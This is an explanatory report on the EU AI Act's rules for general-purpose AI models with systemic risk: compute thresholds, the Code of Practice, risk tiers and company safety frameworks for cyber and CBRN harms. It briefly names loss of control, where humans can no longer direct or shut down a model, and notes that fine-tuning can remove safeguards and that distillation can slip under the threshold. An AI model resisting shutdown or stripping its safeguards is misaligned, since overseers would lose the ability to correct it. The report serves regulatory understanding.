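# How the EU AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models for cyber, biological and nuclear risks

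## What is the AI Office asked to watch for, and why?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with products, such as recruitment software or chatbots, but a separate chapter deals with the large models underneath many of those products. That chapter places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, who must find out whether their models could contribute to large-scale harm and must reduce the danger. The harms include large-scale cyberattacks, and attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) material. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has sole power to enforce the chapter and does so through its AI Office.

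### The models and the dangers

Under the legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI model is general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples.

The same breadth causes the problem, because a model that is skilled at programming can find a security flaw for an intruder as well as for the program's owner. Each step of an attack on a computer network used to take skilled labour. An attacker typically looks for a vulnerability (a flaw in the software), writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), gets in, and then moves from machine to machine to find something worth stealing or disabling.

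The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, concluded in a formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), that the newest models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems. Writing a working exploit used to take experts days or weeks, and a model can now do it in minutes or hours. Software makers have usually had about 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder made it public. Much of the worry is therefore that defenders may have too little time to repair flaws before they are exploited. The Board accepted that defenders will gain from the same models, but expected attackers to gain more in the short to medium term.

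An unnamed industry representative told the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), that one company had registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. After the company started using tools built on frontier models, the number rose to about 500 a day. This is a single anecdote about a company using the tools for its own defence, but an attacker with the same tools and access to the same code could presumably find largely the same vulnerabilities.

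With weapons, a model cannot do the whole job, because somebody still has to obtain materials and equipment and handle them without being caught or killed. A model can explain specialist literature to a person without the training, answer follow-up questions, and help work out why something failed. The value of this help probably varies a good deal among the four categories. A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which states guard closely, whereas lack of know-how is a larger part of the obstacle in biology. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) singles out biology as another area in which model capabilities keep increasing and misuse could threaten public health and security, though it gives no figures.

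### Why the law regulates the model as well as the product

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface. Its rules for systems depend on what people use the system for. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use.

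This difference matters a lot for cyberattacks and weapons. No company sells a product for making nerve agents, so a law that looked only at intended uses would not cover that risk. An attacker would misuse an ordinary assistant or coding tool, or download a model and run it outside any commercial product. A model's capabilities also largely carry over into everything that companies build on it. The company that trained the model is best placed to test it thoroughly and change it, while a small firm renting access over the internet can do little of either.

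In its own, more modest explanation, the Commission stresses that firms building on a model need to understand it to meet their own obligations under the Act. That is a good reason for documentation duties, but it does little to explain why the AI Office should watch for bioweapons risks. The argument about where the capability sits explains that better.

One weakness in this argument is that what a model can do also depends on its surroundings: the tools it can operate, the computing power available when it runs, and the software that steers it through a long task. The Commission treats the choice between measures for the model and measures for the system as an open and important question. The duties apply to the model, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for providers, has providers take the model's reasonably foreseeable surroundings into account when they assess it.

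### What makes a risk "systemic"

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk using three elements, and a risk must meet all of them. This differs from the meaning in banking, where a systemic risk is one that can bring down the whole system.

It must, to begin with, be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The yardstick therefore moves as the technology does. On a natural reading, help that anybody could get from a textbook or a much older model falls outside the definition, however unpleasant the subject. (The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than a set amount of computation.)

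The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. This condition reflects one of the Act's stated aims, which is to improve the working of the EU's internal market. The impact can come from the model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These negative effects include an attack on hospital networks or the release of a toxic agent. Because the effects need only be reasonably foreseeable, the Commission does not have to wait for an attack to happen first.

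The last element is that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the firms that build on the model to the people who use it. Cyberattacks fit this easily. A weapons attack fits less obviously, since it might involve one small group and one occasion. The sensible reading is that the capability spreads, because a model that would help one such group would help any other with the same access. The Code, as copied on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, supports this reading. It lists further characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic but aren't essential, including that a small number of actors can cause disproportionate harm. Others are speed, knock-on effects and damage that is hard or impossible to reverse.

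The tie to the most advanced capabilities is the most open to dispute of the three elements. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier models, because they feared the rules would otherwise spread to hundreds of models. The Commission took a looser view in March 2025, explaining that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or the software around them.

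ENISA's findings raise a problem for the narrow reading. The agency expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach a level similar to today's frontier models within 9 to 12 months. It also reports that skilled security experts can get comparable results with existing models. If that is right, a capability may remain dangerous long after it stops being unique to frontier models. The Commission has said that the class of covered models may change with the state of the art and with society's adaptation to it. That seems the right test, but the two may not change at the same speed.

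### Where the texts name cyberattacks and weapons

Recital 110, part of the preamble that explains the Act, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, including lower barriers to developing weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities. It also covers unintended problems in controlling autonomous models. Article 3(65) does not mention CBRN or cyber risks. A recital guides how courts and officials read a law but creates no duty of its own.

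The Code turns those examples into a list of four "specified systemic risks", which every provider that signs its safety chapter agrees to consider. One is "Risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". The Code defines another, cyber offence, as "Risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". Such systems would include power grids and other critical infrastructure.

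Both definitions cover the risk that a model could significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they could achieve. The first mostly concerns people who could not have managed an attack before, while the second includes people who already could. A provider that tested only whether its model helps beginners would therefore miss much of what the definitions cover.

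Unlike the cyber offence entry, which covers only attacks, the CBRN entry includes accidents, so it applies to a well-meaning user who causes a release. It also covers every stage from the design and acquisition of a weapon or material to its release and use. For cyber offence, the Code instead gives examples: automated discovery of vulnerabilities, generation of exploits, operational use and the scaling-up of attacks.

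The other two risks on the list are loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation, in which a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

### The Act, the guidelines and the Code

These texts differ in legal force. The Act is binding, so a provider of a covered model must assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not it has signed anything.

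The European Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets key terms in the Act, such as who counts as a provider. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them is in effect relying on the Court to disagree with the Commission.

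The Code is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which had more than 1,400 participants, and the European Commission published the Code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and a Safety and Security chapter for the few whose models carry systemic risk. According to the Commission, the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years.

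A company that signs the Code mainly gains predictability. The AI Office concentrates on whether the company keeps to the Code, and the Commission may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. Signing does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Its duties still cover cyberattacks and weapons, but it has more room to argue about what those duties require, because the binding article is general and the detailed definitions are in the Code.

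### Who does what

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 88* page. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency, and the Act's references to it legally mean the Commission. The Commission's powers range from demanding information to imposing fines.

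National authorities supervise most AI systems, but not the models inside them. An authority that needs help with its work can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, under the second paragraph of the same article, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the AI Office's supervision to systems that come from the same corporate group as the model they run on, with some exceptions. So the AI Office generally supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT, while the Dutch authorities normally supervise a recruitment tool that an unrelated Dutch firm builds on an OpenAI model.

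The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and the national authorities. The panel can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, which may lead the Commission to classify the model as having systemic risk.

ENISA advises, issues guidance and helps EU countries cooperate on cybersecurity, but it has no enforcement powers over model providers under the AI Act. The Commission's Action Plan gives it two new jobs. One is to help write a blueprint for how European organisations can get access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The other is to build, with the Commission's research centre, a secure platform for trying out AI in cyber defence, though the plan expressly excludes AI Act compliance checks from the platform's purpose. ENISA has some access to technical knowledge that the AI Office could use. It supports the Commission department responsible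 for digital policy, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

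Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named CBRN incidents and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Omnibus had just postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the date when enforcement for models began.

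Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, whatever name the company sells it under. A product launched in 2026 can therefore legally count as an older model, and the Commission acknowledges that the later deadline may apply to it. Outsiders often cannot tell which deadline applies, because that can depend on training details the company has not published.

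## Which models are covered?

The extra duties apply to a model only if it is general-purpose and also carries systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or forecast the weather is out of scope, however much computation its training used. A specialised tool for designing proteins would probably also fall outside these rules, even if it were more useful to a weapons maker than any chatbot.

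Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities (those of the most advanced models), or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. In practice, the Commission doesn't expect providers of models below this threshold to notify anyone or follow the safety duties, unless it has designated their model.

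### Working out the number

For a typical large language model, the guidelines offer this approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains where the 6 comes from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

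Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6% more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is different:

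6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

This model is below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the threshold.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would pass 10^25 operations in about 18 days. Providers may choose their own method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

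### What the estimate misses

A published token count usually covers only the first and largest stage of training, so a calculation based on it leaves out later stages. Companies often follow the first stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Later training used to require little computation. Erben and colleagues estimate that one part of it, fine-tuning on example answers, took about 1% of the initial computation for Llama 3.1 405B. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, later training took roughly 20% of the total.

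The legal count includes more than the formula does. The European Commission wants providers to count all computation that directly changes the model's parameters, plus any used to generate private training data, including data they discard. Reinforcement learning therefore counts, but outsiders can rarely see how much a provider used. The 70-billion-parameter model above would cross the threshold if later training added about 60% to its initial computation.

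Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a bigger gap. The computation that produced those outputs counts toward the new model's total if the outputs are private, but the computation that trained the stronger model does not. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a large model, then distill much of its capability into a small one that stays under 10^25. If the same company made both, the AI Office might argue that they are legally one model because they descend from the same large training run. It couldn't make that argument if a rival had distilled the small model.

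Computation at run time doesn't count toward the training total. Many current models do better on hard problems when they have longer to reason, so two models with the same total can differ a lot in what they achieve.

### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification should give the estimate of training compute to two significant figures and explain the method. Large training runs take months of planning, so the Commission expects companies to make this estimate before the main run starts. The AI Office may therefore hear of a model before there is anything to test. It is less clear how far the other duties bind a company before release.

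A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The usual argument would be that the model isn't among the most advanced, and this presumably becomes easier to argue as competitors' models improve.

A provider can't take its model out of the class by showing that it has safeguards, such as refusing questions about nerve agents, because the Commission considers that the risk remains and that safeguards are part of managing it. This seems right, since refusals can fail. The provider's duties continue while the Commission reviews its case, and stop only if the Commission agrees. If the facts then change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again.

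### Designation

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which are listed on Mishcon de Reya's page *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, how autonomously the model can act, which tools it can use and how widely people use it. None of the criteria is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks, although autonomy and tools matter a good deal for cyberattacks.

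A designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case the duties run from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission may fine the provider.

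### Companies that modify someone else's model

Thousands of companies adapt existing models, and the Commission did not want all of them to count as providers. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough threshold, the guidelines treat a change as significant if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

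For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, the same as training the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations. A company that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach this level.

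The rule works for companies that make a model much more capable, but it works poorly when someone removes a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original computation. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the AI Office could still argue that such a change significantly altered the systemic risk. Otherwise the original provider remains responsible. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of changes this large, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

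### Open-weight and Chinese models

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights (the trained parameters) and basic information about it, are exempt from some duties. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to firms that build on the model, and non-EU providers don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get an extra licence.

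The three exemptions for open models don't apply if the model carries systemic risk. The Commission justifies the exemptions on the grounds that open models help research and are already fairly transparent, but neither makes a model less dangerous. Attackers can download the weights too, and nobody can recall the copies.

The Act applies to providers wherever they are based. A Chinese company that uploads a model for download in the EU as part of its business has placed it on the market, even if the download is free. If the model carries systemic risk, the most important practical effect is that the company loses the third exemption and must have a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission's first requests for information, in August 2026, also went to unnamed Chinese companies.

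Some strong Chinese models may be below the threshold, however. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and the formula counts only those in use. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts it at about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a third of the threshold. To cover a model like this, the Commission would have to designate it.

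A foreign developer can also clearly bar others from distributing or using its model in the EU. If a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the European Commission considers that firm the provider. The duties then fall on a company that did not train the model and may know little about how it was trained.

### How many models are covered now?

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026. In late 2024 the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" developed such models. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 operations at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25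 to 2,007.

The Code's signatories are only a rough guide to which companies have covered models, because a company without one may also sign. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, along with X, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed. Adding a few Chinese companies probably brings the number of providers close to the chairs' range, though the number of models may be much larger.

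Press reports also say that more than 30 companies received information requests in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the requests were about copyright and summaries of training data, which concern all general-purpose models, whereas Arab 48 says the replies were about safety. If Mondaq's more detailed account is right, the figure is of little use for estimating how many companies have systemic-risk models.

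The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Omnibus amendments. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

### Is training computation a good sign of danger?

Erben and colleagues report that models trained with more computation are reliably better at predicting the next token and somewhat better on average across many tasks. However, computation is a poor predictor of performance on any single task. This is a serious weakness when assessing cyber and biological risks, because writing an exploit or working out why a virus culture failed is a single task. Targeted training can also improve a specific skill with very little extra computation. In one experiment cited by Erben and colleagues, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a mathematics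 test after about 2% more computation.

The opposite criticism is that the threshold covers too many models. The computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold that once covered only the most advanced models soon covers ordinary ones too. The Code's chairs, who expected hundreds of models to pass the threshold within a few years, urged the Commission to update it, give providers a quick way to contest their classification, and explore thresholds based on capabilities. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that the AI Office could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B would then fall below the threshold. They also acknowledged that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers need less and less computation to reach the same capability.

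Still, a simple computation threshold has advantages. A company can work out how much computation it will use before training begins, and outsiders can partly check that figure against the chips the company owns. The threshold mostly spares small firms, because so much computation is expensive. It is also fairly hard to game, because cutting computation usually makes the model worse. Capability tests lack this certainty. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, points out that models quickly reach top scores on benchmarks and that there is no standard approach to benchmarking. It supports keeping the computation threshold for now and adding a capability-based alternative.

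The threshold is better for flagging models for review than for measuring how dangerous they are. Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because nobody has to tell the AI Office about a model below the threshold. Flagging a harmless model creates some work for its provider and the AI Office, but the provider can contest the classification. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would save staff time but leave more dangerous models for the AI Office to find by itself, so it makes sense only if the Commission is also willing to designate models below the threshold.

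## What must a provider do before and after releasing a model?

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives every provider of a systemic-risk model four duties. According to a plain-language version by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider must evaluate the model to find and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate any such risks the model may create, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure.

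The Act leaves many questions open, such as how much risk is too much and what a provider should do when a test result is ambiguous. The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into a procedure with ten commitments. Most of the best-known Western providers have signed the chapter, so the AI Office will mostly be checking compliance with this procedure.

### From the Framework to the decision

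A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it handles systemic risk across its models. According to the Code's text on the Future of Life Institute's page, the company sets out in the Framework which capability levels it treats as dangerous, which safeguards it would need at each level, and who in the company is responsible. It also sets "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training computation, at which it runs lighter tests during a model's development. The company must say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead.

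The Framework must also include forecasts. For each risk with defined levels, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. The forecasts are presumably meant to give the AI Office some warning. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed them in March 2026.

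Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full risk assessment, which begins with identifying the risks. Besides cyber offence and CBRN, it must look for other risks, using incident reports, information about similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel.

For each risk, the company then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyber scenario, three criminals might use the model to find a flaw in software that many hospitals run, and lock the hospitals' records before the software's maker can fix the flaw. Under the Code, the company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as both are appropriate.

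The analysis combines evaluations of the model with other evidence, such as past attacks, research literature and interviews with experts. The company also has to do risk modelling, which traces how the model could lead to harm. In the hospital scenario, the company would ask how often the model finds a usable flaw, whether the criminals could carry out the remaining steps themselves, and how quickly the hospitals would react.

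The company uses this to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If it puts the chance of the hospital attack at 0.1% to 1% a year and the damage at €1 billion to €10 billion, the expected damage is between €1 million and €100 million a year, a range too wide to be much use. The Code also accepts a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". These scores reflect the uncertainty better, but two companies may score the same risk differently.

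Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and goes through the assessment again.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

The decision depends on risk tiers, levels of dangerous capability the company defines in advance. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies must use tiers for cyber offence and CBRN, but for some other risks they can use different criteria if tiers don't suit.

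CSET considers defining the next tier early to be the critical feature of the tiers, because companies then can't easily adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. A company that waited until it had a finished model and a launch date would be tempted to set the threshold just above whatever the model could do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives a concrete example in its template, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches the template's cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to check the identity of users who want its advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient, and the Code doesn't prescribe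 them.

Reaching a tier therefore doesn't rule out release. The company has to judge the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. It may sell a model that can write a dangerous exploit if it can justify its belief that attackers won't be able to use the model for that.

The company must also leave a safety margin because tests may understate what the model can do, the model may become more capable after the assessment, and people may find ways around the safeguards. In METR's example, a company whose model can complete five-hour challenges might treat the eight-hour tier as reached, because better software around the model could soon let it complete eight-hour challenges. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

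In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its highest level, in Astra, a model it was still developing. Although it had not established that Astra had these capabilities, it tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. OpenAI took these steps under its own voluntary Preparedness Framework, but treating a capability as present when it can't be ruled out is the kind of caution that the Code's margin calls for.

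The central rule, in Measure 4.2 of the Code, is that a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or look likely to become so soon, the signatory must act before going further. It may have to hold the model back, restrict who can use it, or withdraw it from the market.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

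Each company defines its own risk tiers. The Code sets no maximum probability for a biological attack, for example, and does not require the AI Office to approve the tiers before the company uses them.

The most common complaint about the system is that companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. This is a serious complaint because a company earns money from releasing a model, while most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on other people. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. In Lena's view, nobody holds companies accountable for these decisions or requires companies to disclose them as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible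 without dictating them.

In 2025, however, the Code's drafters had neither well-founded official limits nor a consensus to copy. CSET cites assessments that found companies had almost universally left acceptable risk undefined, so they could define it when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic had hoped that the thresholds in its own safety policy would create more agreement about AI risks, but later acknowledged that they had not.

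A signatory must also explain in its Framework how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and then defend its decision for each model, including the safety margin. It must keep a record of its key decisions and show it to the AI Office on request. Martino Lena's point about disclosure is therefore too strong for what signatories disclose to the AI Office, though it largely holds for what they disclose to the public.

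The AI Office also receives every signatory's Framework without redactions, so it can see if one company's tier is much laxer than its competitors'. It can then argue that the company is failing its duties under Article 55, which apply whatever tier the company sets in its Framework. But the AI Office would have to win that argument on the technical merits, against people who know the model much better than it does.

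Competition makes the problem harder. Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may take more risk than it otherwise would because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. This has some logic, since holding back a model prevents less harm if attackers can already use an equally dangerous one. But a second dangerous model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to break, and if every company can use a rival's release to justify its own, they all end up following the standards of the laxest company.

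The Taskforce discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), a German trade report, says the AI Office had not yet presented a final method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

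### How companies define their tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework the company maintains under the Code. It has three tiers for cyber offence and three for CBRN, while METR's template has one for each.

| | Cyber offence | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tier 1 | Help equivalent to public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts |
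| OpenAI, tier 2 | Substantial help to small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Meaningful help that enables people with basic technical training to create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, tier 3 | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the production of a biological threat without human help |
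| METR's example | Solving, with 50% reliability, challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Expert-level guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people |

METR's tiers are roughly comparable to OpenAI's second tier. The biggest difference is how easily an outsider could check them. METR's cyber tier includes a number, whereas reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "substantial" help or a "reasonably hardened" target. OpenAI does set levels of test performance in advance that suggest a model may have reached a tier, but it then makes a holistic judgement using other evidence, such as expert opinion.

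For biology, METR compares models with each other, which avoids the problem of measuring real attacks. It presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as three models from 2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Their developers had all taken precautions because the models might have reached a similar threshold. This test is easy to apply, but current models have presumably passed that level. METR notes that a company whose models have passed it needs a second, higher tier, and suggests one for models that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

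OpenAI's second CBRN tier measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots became common. If the comparison were with last year's model, each new model might add only a little, and a company's models could go from harmless to very dangerous without ever crossing the threshold.

Neither document has a tier for nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI cites classified knowledge and the difficulty of obtaining fissile material as reasons, and promises more work on these threats. METR leaves out nuclear weapons for a similar reason, and radiological ones because it expects relatively few deaths. The Code's definition of CBRN risk names all four categories. A company could argue that a biological tier is enough because the Code treats CBRN as a single risk, but without a nuclear tier it hasn't decided in advance what it would do about a model that gave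 significant nuclear help.

A provider may also have to extend its published scale of risk tiers. When OpenAI announced its summary on 28 May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the summary's third cyber tier is worded almost identically to the framework's "critical" level. Ten weeks later, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. If a model reaches tier 3, OpenAI has to add a fourth, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

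Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains a safety roadmap and rules for regular risk reports, some of them with external review. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers compliance with the EU Code and American state laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, on balance welcomes the rewritten policy as more honest than commitments the company would not keep, but raises the concern that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken theirs. Companies have less room to do that in the EU, where Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code, needs measurable risk tiers for cyber offence and CBRN whatever its voluntary policy contains.

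METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the safety policies of Nvidia and Cohere (another signatory) emphasise risks in particular areas of use rather than focusing solely on catastrophes.

### One model from notification to update

Suppose that a company which has signed the Code is planning a new model, Heron. On 11 January 2027 it works out that the training will pass 10^25 operations. Its latest possible dates, for a release on 1 June, would be these:

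| Date | What the company must have done |
|---|---|
| 25 January 2027 | Notified the Commission, within two weeks of learning that Heron will pass the threshold |
| 22 February 2027 | Confirmed its Framework, meaning that the company has given its internal approvals, within four weeks of the notification |
| 1 March 2027 | Given the AI Office the full Framework, within five business days of confirming it |
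| 1 June 2027 | Given the AI Office the Model Report, by the day of release |
| 22 June 2027 | Sent the full Model Report if it has used the extension of 15 business days |
| 1 December 2027 | Sent an updated Model Report, six months after the first |
| 1 June 2028 | Reviewed whether the Framework is still adequate and whether it has kept to it, 12 months after release |

The company must also confirm the Framework at least two weeks before release. This makes no difference for Heron, because the four-week limit comes much earlier. But if the company wanted to release Heron three weeks after the notification, it would have only one week to confirm the Framework.

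A company can get an extension for the Model Report only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must also send an interim report without delay that contains its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The detailed test results can come later.

The six-monthly update applies only to a company's most capable models. The company can skip it if Heron's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if Heron qualifies under the Code's exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

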